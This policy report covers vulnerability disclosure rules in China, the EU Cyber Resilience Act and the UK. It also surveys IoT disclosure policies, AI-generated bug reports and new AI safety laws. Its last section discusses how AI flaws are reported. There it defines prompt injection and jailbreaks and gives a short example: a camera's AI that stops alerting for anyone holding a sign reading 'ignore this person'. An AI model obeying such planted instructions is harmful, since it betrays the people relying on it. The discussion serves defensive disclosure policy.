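The rules also restrict finders. They may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they consult the vendor and go through the ministries. They may not release tools for exploiting the flaw, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's vendor. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore still report an unpublished flaw to the American company whose product has it, but apparently not to CERT/CC, the American coordinator.

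The text encourages finders to notify vendors and does not expressly order them to notify the ministry. But in December 2021 Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source component that Alibaba Cloud did not make. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer from this case in *Sleight of hand* that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code.

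### The evidence that reports reach state hackers

An unpatched flaw is useful to an intelligence service, which can use it to break into systems whose owners have no defence yet. Cary and Del Rosso traced who can see the reports that companies file:

1. The industry ministry's platform receives the report. The 2021 rules require it to pass the information to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, China's national response team.
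2. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to build the information into security services.
3. The partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies attack as well as defence.

The rules themselves set out the first step, and the evidence for the others comes from the database's charter and lists of partners. These documents are good evidence that state hackers have access to the reports, but they do not show that anyone has used a reported flaw in an attack.

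Some other evidence suggests that the Chinese state uses reported flaws for hacking. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were exploiting more previously unknown flaws, and called the new rules a likely cause. However, as Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge, Microsoft had less than a year of data. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017) had earlier examined a different database, which the security ministry runs. Its statistical analysis suggested that the ministry held back serious flaws while its hackers used them.

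Cary and Del Rosso also estimate that security companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year to the security ministry's own database. They calculated this figure from the minimum contributions required of the database's members. It does not measure reports under the two-day rule.

The reports may also help China defend itself. If security companies can read them, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. But one foreign manufacturer that complied told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports about flaws others had found in its products, and that the number of reports from China had fallen. CNCERT/CC's public database of flaws in industrial equipment also added only ten entries in 2022, down from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020. CNCERT/CC may have been waiting for patches before publishing, but it is also possible that vendors were never told about some of the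 flaws.

The Atlantic Council found no clear early fall in Chinese researchers' reports to foreign vendors, although many people had expected the rules to stop them. It counted the researchers whom several large software companies credited for reports. Microsoft was a possible exception, as its reports from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 dropped from 691 before July 2020 to 11 afterwards. The trade restrictions that the US government placed on Qihoo in June 2020 were a more likely cause of that drop than the rules.

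### Article 14: two triggers and three deadlines

Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reporting after two kinds of event. The article has applied since 11 September 2026, fifteen months earlier than most of the Act.

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A recital excludes flaws found through good-faith testing, so a manufacturer does not have to notify the authorities when a researcher breaks into their own router and reports how.

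An incident counts as severe if it harms a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or puts malicious code into the product or a user's systems. It also counts if it is only "capable of" doing so, which could cover many break-ins. The product itself need not have a flaw. For example, an attacker might break into the manufacturer's servers and slip malicious code into its updates.

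For both triggers, the manufacturer reports in three steps:

| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware | Member states where the product is available, if known | The same, and whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the manufacturer and users can do | The nature of the incident, a first assessment, and what the manufacturer and users can do |
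| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available: severity, impact, the fix, and any information about the attacker | Within one month after the 72-hour notification: severity, impact, likely cause and countermeasures |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, after it becomes aware of either event. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRT may inform users itself. Users can receive this notice well before the advisory that the handling duties require, because the advisory is due only when an update is available.

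The reporting duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies, and it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. However, manufacturers need not search their old products for signs of attack. They also don't have to report exploitation they already knew about when the duty began, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). If burglars exploited the camera company's obsolete fourth model, the company would have to tell the authorities but might have no duty to repair it.

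### A dated timeline for one exploited flaw

Suppose the camera company is based in the Netherlands and also sells in Germany and France. This time, somebody has been using the flaw to watch people's homes.

- **Monday 1 March 2027.** A customer reports that the video opens without a password. The customer tested their own camera, so the company has nothing to notify.
- **Wednesday 10 March.** Engineers reproduce the flaw. The company still has no duty to report, because it has no evidence of an attack.
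- **Thursday 11 March.** Staff find in the server logs that one unknown address has opened video from 40 homes. It could be an attacker, or a technician running tests.
- **Friday 12 March, 15:00.** The team rules out the innocent explanations. The company is now aware of active exploitation, and the clock starts. By evening it has switched off remote viewing and emailed the affected owners.
- **Saturday 13 March, 15:00.** The early warning is due.
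- **Monday 15 March, 15:00.** The fuller notification is due. The company describes the flaw in general terms, explains that it has switched off remote viewing, and marks the information as sensitive because no patch exists.
- **Friday 26 March.** The final report is due, if switching off remote viewing counts as a mitigating measure.
- **Friday 30 April.** The company releases the update and an advisory.
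- **Friday 14 May.** The final report is due, if only the update counts.

The European Union's Act and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* describe the last deadline differently. The Act starts the 14 days when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, which suggests a deadline of 26 March. The factsheet mentions only a corrective measure, such as a patch. The Act prevails over the factsheet, so the safer course is to file by 26 March and add details of the update later.

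The early warning is due on a Saturday, so the company needs someone on duty who can recognise a reportable event and access the reporting system. A large software company will already have such a person, but a firm with one security engineer may not.

### From the reporting platform to national CSIRTs

The company files its report on the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA built and runs. It must choose the right national CSIRT, normally the one in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. For the camera company, that is the Dutch CSIRT. If it chose the German one instead, it might have to file again, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

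A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU reports in the country of the authorised representative that acts for most of its products. If it has no such representative, it reports in the country of its main importer or, failing that, its main distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where most of its users live.

The Dutch CSIRT and ENISA normally see the report at the same time. The Dutch CSIRT then forwards it without delay to the German and French CSIRTs, because the cameras are sold in Germany and France. Each CSIRT also gives its national market surveillance authority the information it needs to enforce the Act. One report about a camera sold in all 27 member states could therefore reach 27 CSIRTs and as many enforcement authorities, possibly before a patch exists.

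### When a CSIRT may hold a report back

A manufacturer cannot postpone its own report. However, Article 16 lets the first CSIRT delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, particularly if the manufacturer asks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. If the concern is the sensitivity of the report, the CSIRT must judge that sharing would do more harm than good, and that limits on who may read or forward the report would not solve the problem. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

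- The manufacturer expects to provide a patch or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the CSIRT must share the report.
- The report contains enough information for somebody to build an attack.
- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the others to protect their countries.
- The CSIRT learned of the flaw while acting as the intermediary in a coordinated disclosure. It may then wait until the parties agree to disclosure, but no longer than strictly necessary.

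A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a particular counterpart if that counterpart has been breached or if the CSIRT has good reason to think it cannot keep information confidential. If attackers compromise the platform itself, the CSIRT can stop using it to pass on reports. The delay is optional in all these cases.

The camera company could not rely on the 72-hour condition because its patch was still seven weeks away. It would have a better case under the last condition if it had already asked the Dutch CSIRT to coordinate with the chip maker and the other camera brands. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to involve a coordinator early, which is optional under ISO/IEC 29147.

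ENISA normally still sees everything during these delays. It receives only an outline of the 72-hour notification if the manufacturer invokes one of three "particularly exceptional" circumstances: attackers have exploited the flaw only in the first CSIRT's country, further sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or further sharing would create an imminent high security risk. If ENISA sees a systemic risk to the internal market, it must recommend that the CSIRT share the full report.

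### The 2023 letter against early reporting

The Commission's original proposal required manufacturers to notify ENISA within 24 hours, Computer Weekly reported. On 3 October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating, dozens of security experts asked them to drop or change the requirement. The signatories included experts from Google, Trend Micro and the research group Citizen Lab, according to EFF, a digital rights group that joined them. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI calls for revision of disclosure rules in CRA* describes a separate letter to the European Parliament that raised similar concerns.

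The experts made three objections in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). First, governments could use the reports for spying, and almost no member state had transparent oversight to prevent it. Second, a collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who had already stolen vulnerabilities from some of the best-protected institutions in the world. Even a report without technical details could help them, because a skilled person who knows a flaw exists may be able to find it. Third, manufacturers might become less willing to hear from researchers if each report led to government notifications.

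The third objection was the weakest, at least once the final text made clear that good-faith research does not trigger the duty to report. Most researchers' reports concern flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The other two objections are harder to dismiss, and China is the obvious example for the first.

The official case for reporting is that an attacker already knows about the flaw, so keeping it secret no longer protects the people under attack. A CSIRT that knows about it can warn hospitals or power companies to disconnect the product. The Act's recitals add that most products are sold across the EU, so an attack in one country threatens the others, and that authorities need the information to supervise the market.

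This case is reasonable, but it depends on CSIRTs being able to act quickly on a short description. Cary and Del Rosso, arguing against a similar duty in the United States, doubt that governments can. They cite an average of nine days between a report and a patch in 2018–2019, which leaves officials little time, and note that the US government does not defend private networks. But nine days is a long time for a hospital under attack, and European CSIRTs do have a duty to help such organisations. A leak could also make matters much worse even after the first attack, because many more attackers could learn of the flaw.

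### What the legislators changed

Under the final text, a national CSIRT receives the report along with ENISA and can limit who sees it next. The letter's signatories had asked for four specific changes if the duty stayed:

| Request in the letter | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Forbid agencies to use or share reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack | Articles 14 to 17 contain no such ban |
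| Require a report only after a protection is public, within 72 hours | Rejected; the first report is due 24 hours after awareness |
| Exclude flaws exploited in good-faith research | Accepted, in the definition and a recital |
| Use ISO/IEC 29147 as the baseline for reporting | Articles 14 to 17 do not mention it |

The changes partly address the concern about leaks. The first report contains almost no technical information, and the second need only describe the "general nature" of the flaw and the attack. ENISA and the CSIRTs must also follow strict security rules when they share information about unpatched flaws, and share it only with those who need to know. Still, the letter had warned that a little information can be enough for attackers, and the European Commission accepts that in rare cases a notification could let even unskilled attackers build a working exploit.

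The changes do much less to limit spying. The first CSIRT to receive a report can delay sharing it with other countries, but nothing in Articles 14 to 17 prevents that CSIRT's own government from using the report. The exception for a country's essential interests could even make one government the only one with the full details for a while. A ban on offensive use would have been hard to enforce because intelligence services work in secret, but it would have given officials a legal reason to refuse requests from those services.

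The EU system still differs greatly from China's. It collects far fewer flaws, because most vulnerabilities never meet the test of active exploitation. It also does not stop finders from publishing or working with foreign coordinators. The reports would also be less useful to a spy agency, since attackers are already using each flaw and the manufacturer must fix it without delay if the handling duties apply.

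### How much evidence is "reliable"

The duty depends on reliable evidence of exploitation, which the manufacturer is usually the first to see and may prefer not to look for. The Act does not define "reliable". A recital refers to cases where the manufacturer "establishes" that a malicious actor caused a breach by using the flaw, which suggests that suspicion is not enough. Logs showing that an intruder accessed customers' cameras would probably qualify, while an anonymous post boasting of an attack probably would not. Many cases will fall in between, such as a customer's unexplained data leak or a warning from a security company that won't share its evidence.

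In guidance published on 27 July 2026, the Commission said that a manufacturer becomes aware once its own initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, as Jones Day explains. The guidance is not binding, though authorities are likely to follow it. This definition avoids many reports about false alarms, but it also gives a manufacturer some control over when the reporting period starts, because a slow assessment postpones awareness.

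In the timeline above, the camera company assessed the logs within a day. If it had taken three weeks, an authority could argue that a competent company would have known much sooner, but the authority might struggle to prove it. At launch, the platform did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Companies therefore have to keep their own records to show that they reported on time, and those records are also the main evidence against a company that reported late.

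Under-reporting is also a risk for other reasons. A company that keeps few logs will seldom find reliable evidence, and Article 14 does not require it to keep more. Reporting also brings the product to the attention of the authority that can fine the manufacturer. The Act provides that the "mere act of notification" does not increase liability, but a company can still face consequences for what the report reveals, such as a flaw it had ignored for months.

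Outsiders can reduce the risk, because anyone may voluntarily tell a CSIRT or ENISA about an exploited flaw. The CSIRT must then inform the manufacturer, which can hardly claim ignorance afterwards. But the platform did not accept voluntary reports at launch, and Markovic says ENISA plans to add them in a later phase.

### The first months

The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. The first version worked only in English and only through web forms, so manufacturers could not file automatically from their own systems. Each company can register one main representative and up to 20 others. The CSIRT has to confirm that they act for the company, but a representative can file up to 20 notifications while waiting. Without this allowance, a company that first registered during an attack could miss the 24-hour deadline while waiting for confirmation.

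ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November and was still updating its instructions afterwards, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. That page does not give the number of reports received. There is still no public sign of a leak from the platform or a penalty for late reporting, but fewer than three months have passed, and a well-hidden leak or an unreported attack would not be visible yet.

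The Act requires ENISA to produce a technical report on trends every two years and submit it to a group of national authorities. The first is due by September 2028. Article 17 does not require ENISA to publish the full report or to count the attacks that manufacturers failed to report. Researchers could estimate that number by comparing manufacturers' notifications with public lists of exploited flaws from security companies and governments, but they would need ENISA to release at least the number of notifications and the products concerned.

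## 2018 to 2026: What manufacturers did before and after the rules

In 2018, about one in ten makers of popular connected devices had a public policy for reporting security flaws. By 2025, about four in ten did. Binding rules probably explain some of that increase, but it is hard to say how much. Nearly all the evidence is about what companies put on their websites, which is a poor guide to whether they answer reports or fix flaws.

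### Eight years of checking websites

The longest record of manufacturers' disclosure policies is a yearly survey by the consultancy Copper Horse for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. The researchers identify manufacturers of connected products from the best-seller lists of popular online shops around the world, then look for a vulnerability disclosure policy on each manufacturer's website. Each manufacturer counts once, however many devices it sells.

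The sample has grown from 332 manufacturers to 491. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give these results:

| Year | Share with a policy | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | UK publishes its voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | UK consults on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | UK decides to legislate; ETSI publishes EN 303 645 |
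| 2021 | 21.6% | UK bill enters Parliament |
| 2022 | 27.1% | UK Act becomes law in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Ministers make the UK Regulations |
| 2024 | 35.6% | UK duties begin in April; EU adopts the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Second year of the UK duties |

The sample grew much larger in 2023, and the new firms evidently did worse than the old ones, so that year's dip does not mean that companies were withdrawing their policies. Newly added firms still lower the figure. Only 16 of the 68 manufacturers added in 2025 had a policy.

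The share also varied widely by product in 2025, from 88% for televisions and 81% for Wi-Fi and networking equipment to 33% for security products and 20% for health and fitness devices. In the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024), the foundation's managing director had already remarked on the paradox that security products were among the laggards.

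Results can vary greatly with the sample. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* covered 75 makers of popular devices and found that 28% had no easy-to-find way to report a vulnerability, which implies that 72% had one.

### How much of the rise the rules explain

The headline series has no obvious turning point in April 2024, when the duties under the UK law began. The share rose by 11.6 percentage points in 2024, compared with an average of 4.4 points a year over the whole series, but much of that rise made up for a dip in 2023. A straight line from the 2018 result to the 2025 result passes within about 1.5 points of every year except 2023.

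This comparison may understate the law's effect. The enlarged sample contained more firms without policies, so returning to the old trend is itself an improvement. Even so, Panesar and colleagues had expected a faster rise by 2025 and were concerned not to find one. They calculate that at the current rate all manufacturers would have a policy in about 2040, though they expect the Cyber Resilience Act to speed up adoption.

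The content of the policies is better evidence that the law had an effect. The share of manufacturers that had both a policy and some information on timing, as UK law requires, more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 21%, and reached 28% in 2025. Some new policies mention the UK Act, and some are in the legal compliance section of the website, where a finder might not think to look. These companies were probably responding to the law, although EN 303 645 had also included a provision on timelines since 2020.

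Most manufacturers without a vulnerability disclosure policy did not quickly adopt one. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, 24 manufacturers gained a policy, fewer than one in ten of those that had lacked one, and five manufacturers lost theirs. Nearly half of the increase in the number of manufacturers with policies came from those new to the sample.

The lack of a good comparison group makes it difficult to conclude more than this. The UK rules apply to any manufacturer that sells in Britain, wherever it has its headquarters, and a policy on a website is visible worldwide. The share of North American manufacturers with a policy rose from 38% to 45% in 2025, a slightly larger rise than among European ones. Some may have been complying with UK law, and others may have been preparing for the EU's or answering customers' questions. The sample also includes companies that may not sell in Britain,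 so the 59% without a policy are not necessarily all breaking the law.

Customers can influence manufacturers even without a consumer law. Copper Horse also tracks 48 makers of connected equipment for businesses, and 44 of them have a vulnerability disclosure policy. Business buyers often ask about security before they sign a contract, whereas someone buying a smart kettle seldom does. However, the sample is small, and Copper Horse did not examine why these companies adopted their policies.

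### What shops sell

A count of manufacturers gives an obscure brand the same weight as Samsung. To get closer to what people buy, the researchers also check whether the top connected-product brands at 14 retailers, up to 15 at each, have a disclosure policy.

| Retailers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |
| Continental Europe | 61% | 77% |

Three British chains, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, reached 100%. UK retailers have legal duties of their own, which may help explain the British lead. But Amazon's British site, which operates under the same law, had the lowest score of all 14 retailers, at 60%.

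The American increase is the largest, although the United States has no general law that requires these policies. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in method. The researchers counted 29 brands at Walmart in 2024 but capped the list at 15 in 2025, which would tend to leave out lesser-known brands. The comparison between countries in 2025 is therefore more useful than the comparison between years.

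Panesar and colleagues suggest that the remaining problem lies mostly with small brands that sell few units. On Walmart's website they found a GPS tracker for vehicles with no brand name. Anyone who found that the tracker was leaking its owner's location would have nobody to tell. Another connected product carried the name of a company that appeared to sell trousers. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* describes the volume of unbranded smart products on online marketplaces as vast.

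### Compliance in Britain since April 2024

Many manufacturers had told the British government that they would rather be regulated than compete on security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*. In *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology department (DSIT) carried out just before the duties began, manufacturers described the security requirements as mostly straightforward. They complained mainly about which products the law covered, the statement of compliance, and unsold stock that they might have to scrap. Of the 31 who answered a question about their preparations, 21 had taken legal advice.

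The same study shows why companies' own accounts need checking. The researchers identified 394 manufacturers, but only 33 took part, and some declined because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) said they already had a public contact for all their products. When the researchers checked 70 companies' websites themselves, they found evidence of compliance for about a third.

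Several checks followed once the law was in force:

- Within days, Which? looked for published update policies, a separate requirement. It found none for 23% of more than 120 brands, according to The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*.
- The company SafeShark found information on vulnerability disclosure on 41% of manufacturers' websites, as reported in Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*.
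- In the first year, the regulator assessed 82 devices against all three requirements and found some degree of non-compliance in 75% of those in scope, OPSS (2025) reported. It also checked 152 manufacturers' disclosure policies and advised more than half of those businesses of what the law required.
- In the second year it assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 disclosure policies. OPSS did not publish a failure rate for either.

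These samples are not representative of the market, and the regulator chooses its targets by risk. "Some degree of non-compliance" can also mean a missing date on an otherwise good page. Still, meeting the requirement on security reports takes little more than a web page and someone to read the reports, and a large share of the companies checked in the first year seem not to have fully met it.

Companies have had little reason to fear a penalty. In its guidance, *Regulations*, the regulator, OPSS, promised to be "pragmatic and proportionate" and to consider how mature the legislation was. Its published enforcement actions for April 2025 to March 2026 include notices about safety glass, plywood and children's toys, but none under the product security law. OPSS described its work that year as supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement".

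Lenient enforcement makes sense when a law is new, especially when many breaches are probably oversights, but less so for sellers who have ignored the regulator's letters. A manufacturer deciding whether to comply would have found no public example of a company punished in that year. In August 2026 the government was asking businesses about their experience for an interim review of the law, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

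### Publishing a policy, answering reports and fixing flaws

The Copper Horse survey measures whether a manufacturer has published a vulnerability disclosure policy. Its researchers do not send test reports, so they cannot tell whether manufacturers reply to reports.

Qardio, which made heart and blood pressure monitors, met both criteria in the 2025 survey, with a vulnerability disclosure policy and information on timing, even though it appears to have stopped shipping products in the second half of 2024. Customers wrote online that its website kept taking payments until August 2025. Researchers had found several vulnerabilities in its apps and its blood pressure monitor.

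Some companies that are still trading have also failed to maintain their disclosure policies. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Life360, which owns the tracking brand Tile, had a security contact file that had expired almost three years earlier. A finder who encounters a dead link may reasonably doubt that anyone reads the reports.

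HackerOne, which hosts disclosure programmes for other companies, publishes how often each company responds to reports within the times HackerOne recommends. The fitness company Peloton did so for 11% of reports and the barbecue maker Weber for 33%, although both passed the survey's test for policy and timing. Some of the slow cases may have involved difficult hardware flaws, and two companies are too few to represent the industry. Only 18 of the 491 manufacturers use HackerOne, so its figures can cover only a small part of the market.

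The survey has no figures on fixes by consumer device makers. The best figures on fixes come from US civilian agencies, which must accept vulnerability reports under CISA's 2020 directive. CISA offers them a shared platform for receiving and sorting reports. From its launch in July 2021 to the end of 2023, the platform received more than 12,000 submissions. About 2,400 were valid, and agencies had fixed roughly 2,000 of those.

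A repair rate of more than 80% suggests that organisations required to accept and count reports will usually fix the valid ones. But nobody has comparable figures from before the directive, so its effect is uncertain. Agencies also have an easier job than device makers, because they can repair a website themselves in an afternoon, while a camera company may have to wait for a chip maker to supply a fix and then for thousands of owners to install it.

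### Preparing for the EU's rules

Awareness of the Cyber Resilience Act seems much lower than awareness of the UK law was. In a 2026 survey by the Linux Foundation and its security project, OpenSSF, 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. In DSIT's study, 30 of the 33 device makers knew about the UK's rules shortly before they took effect. The two studies covered different groups, and the companies that agreed to talk to the British researchers were probably better informed than most.

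A company cannot meet the Act's 24-hour deadline for reporting an exploited vulnerability if it doesn't know the deadline exists. However, a producer that has never heard of the Act may still handle vulnerabilities well, and some open-source developers have no duties under it.

Even experts have found the EU rules confusing. Panesar and colleagues asked several, including some who had helped write the standards, what manufacturers would have to do about disclosure, and got no common answer. Some confused finders' reports to manufacturers with manufacturers' reports to the authorities. The researchers also criticised the draft standard on vulnerability handling for letting a manufacturer receive reports at its customer service address, even though customer service staff have a long history of mishandling them.

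### AI tools and the number of reports

The rules on vulnerability handling rest on the assumption that reports will arrive at a manageable rate. AI tools have put this in doubt by producing large numbers of reports, false ones at first and valid ones later.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program found in many connected devices, dealt with false vulnerability reports for much of 2025. They estimated that only about one in twenty reports that year described a real vulnerability, but someone still had to read the others and work out why they were wrong. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to submit unchecked chatbot output.

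Within a few months, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the project was getting fewer worthless reports and that the problem was now the large number of good ones. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said the kernel's security list was receiving between five and ten reports a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

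Official bodies have also had trouble keeping up. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to public records of flaws. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would stop adding these details to every record and would prioritize flaws that attackers were already using, as well as flaws in critical software and software used by the federal government. Manufacturers that relied on the database to rank flaws in their components now have to do more of the ranking themselves.

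A well-staffed vendor can cope with a sudden increase in reports, particularly if the reports are good. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The reports included small test cases that reproduced each problem, so Mozilla's engineers could confirm the flaws quickly, and they fixed most of them in the next major release. AI tools can also help a vendor spot duplicate reports and draft fixes.

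A device maker with one security engineer can easily meet the UK's requirement however many reports it receives, because an automatic reply can acknowledge them all. The EU's duty to fix flaws "without delay" is harder to meet. The company may leave trivial flaws for later, but it has to examine every report to know which flaws are trivial. It then has to test each repair on real devices, and AI speeds up that testing much less than it speeds up finding flaws.

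The work also grows for companies that receive no reports themselves. Each time the Linux kernel's maintainers fix a flaw, a company whose camera runs on Linux has to decide whether the camera is affected. If it is, the company has to build an update, test it and send it to every customer.

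## 2023 to 2026: Voluntary AI safety practices start to become law

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Three US states and the EU have since turned some such promises into legal duties. Most of these duties require companies to publish certain information and report certain incidents to the authorities. Legislators have done much less about reports from outsiders, which the rules for connected devices addressed first.

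### Safety frameworks become compulsory

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023, when no law required it.

The White House commitments included some of the same practices. The companies agreed to test their models and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They intended these promises to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

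In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further by promising to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Some companies missed the deadline and faced only criticism. In early 2025, a British minister said in a statement published by the UK Parliament that planned legislation would build on the Seoul commitments.

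California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025), but signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The new law took key elements from a state expert group's report, according to DWT (2025).

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations, as ZwillGen explains. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must:

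- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- give employees who raise concerns a way to do so anonymously.

The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. They can reach $1 million per violation.

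New York and Illinois followed. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, making Illinois the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

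The EU put the duties in a law and most of the detail in a voluntary code. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice or by other means. Meta, for example, refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. This resembles the UK's deemed compliance for consumer devices, except that following the code does not by itself prove that a developer has complied.

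| Text | Status | Main content | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Testing before release, encouraging outside reports, public reporting | July 2023 |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Safety framework with risk limits | May 2024; frameworks due February 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
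| EU code of practice | Voluntary | How to meet the Act, including a safety framework | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Similar duties, plus independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

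California's SB 53 omits the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to stop if the risk is too high. A developer must describe its thresholds, but it chooses those thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one. If a developer's framework includes a promise to stop, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave it out. The EU code is stricter, because signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

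Some of the code is also hard to check. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote "a healthy risk culture", which is harder to check than a published contact address. The interpretation of this commitment was still unsettled in October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that the measure on who is responsible for what needed the most clarification.

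### Reports of AI flaws from outsiders

In 2023, the companies promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly disclosed weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to add AI to their existing bug bounty programmes.

Two years later, practice across the wider industry was uneven. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. It found that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure documents and 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. That 36% is better than the 59% of consumer device makers that had no disclosure policy in 2025, but the paper counted even a security contact alone as a channel.

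The policies that addressed AI mostly covered problems that resembled ordinary security flaws. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries, was in scope in 90% of cases, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, in 71%. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, were in scope in only 27%, and false statements by the model in 17%. Yet most of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies involved harmful or false content, so someone who found such a problem would often have nowhere to report it.

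Companies have a reason for these limits. Suppose the camera company from earlier sections adds an AI feature, built on another company's model, that alerts owners when a stranger approaches. It will sometimes mistake a stranger for a courier. Such errors are expected, and a company that treated each one as a vulnerability would have too many to handle. But a customer might also discover that the feature sends no alert for anyone holding up a sheet of paper that reads "ignore this person", which a burglar could exploit every time.

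Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, tried to separate these cases. They make the same point with a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but an easy method of evading the filter is valuable. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, which can include bias as well as security problems. Their process would work like this:

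1. The developer documents what the model is for, what it is not for and how well it should perform.
2. A finder reports behaviour that contradicts this document, with enough examples to show that it is more than chance.
3. An automated process helps to reproduce the problem.
4. If the two sides disagree, an independent panel decides.

A developer could avoid most reports by describing its model's purpose very narrowly. Cattell and colleagues therefore want the scope to expand when people commonly use a model in ways its developer did not plan for. The panel has no equivalent in ISO/IEC 29147, under which the vendor decides whether a report is valid. A panel is probably more necessary for AI, because honest people can more easily disagree about whether a model is biased than about whether a login page accepts a blank password.

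Cattell later wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper had not covered the proposal's drawbacks, mostly because it was "untested". A public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 tested parts of the proposal, including the panel. This showed the process could work at an organised event, but not that a company would accept a panel's rulings about its main product.

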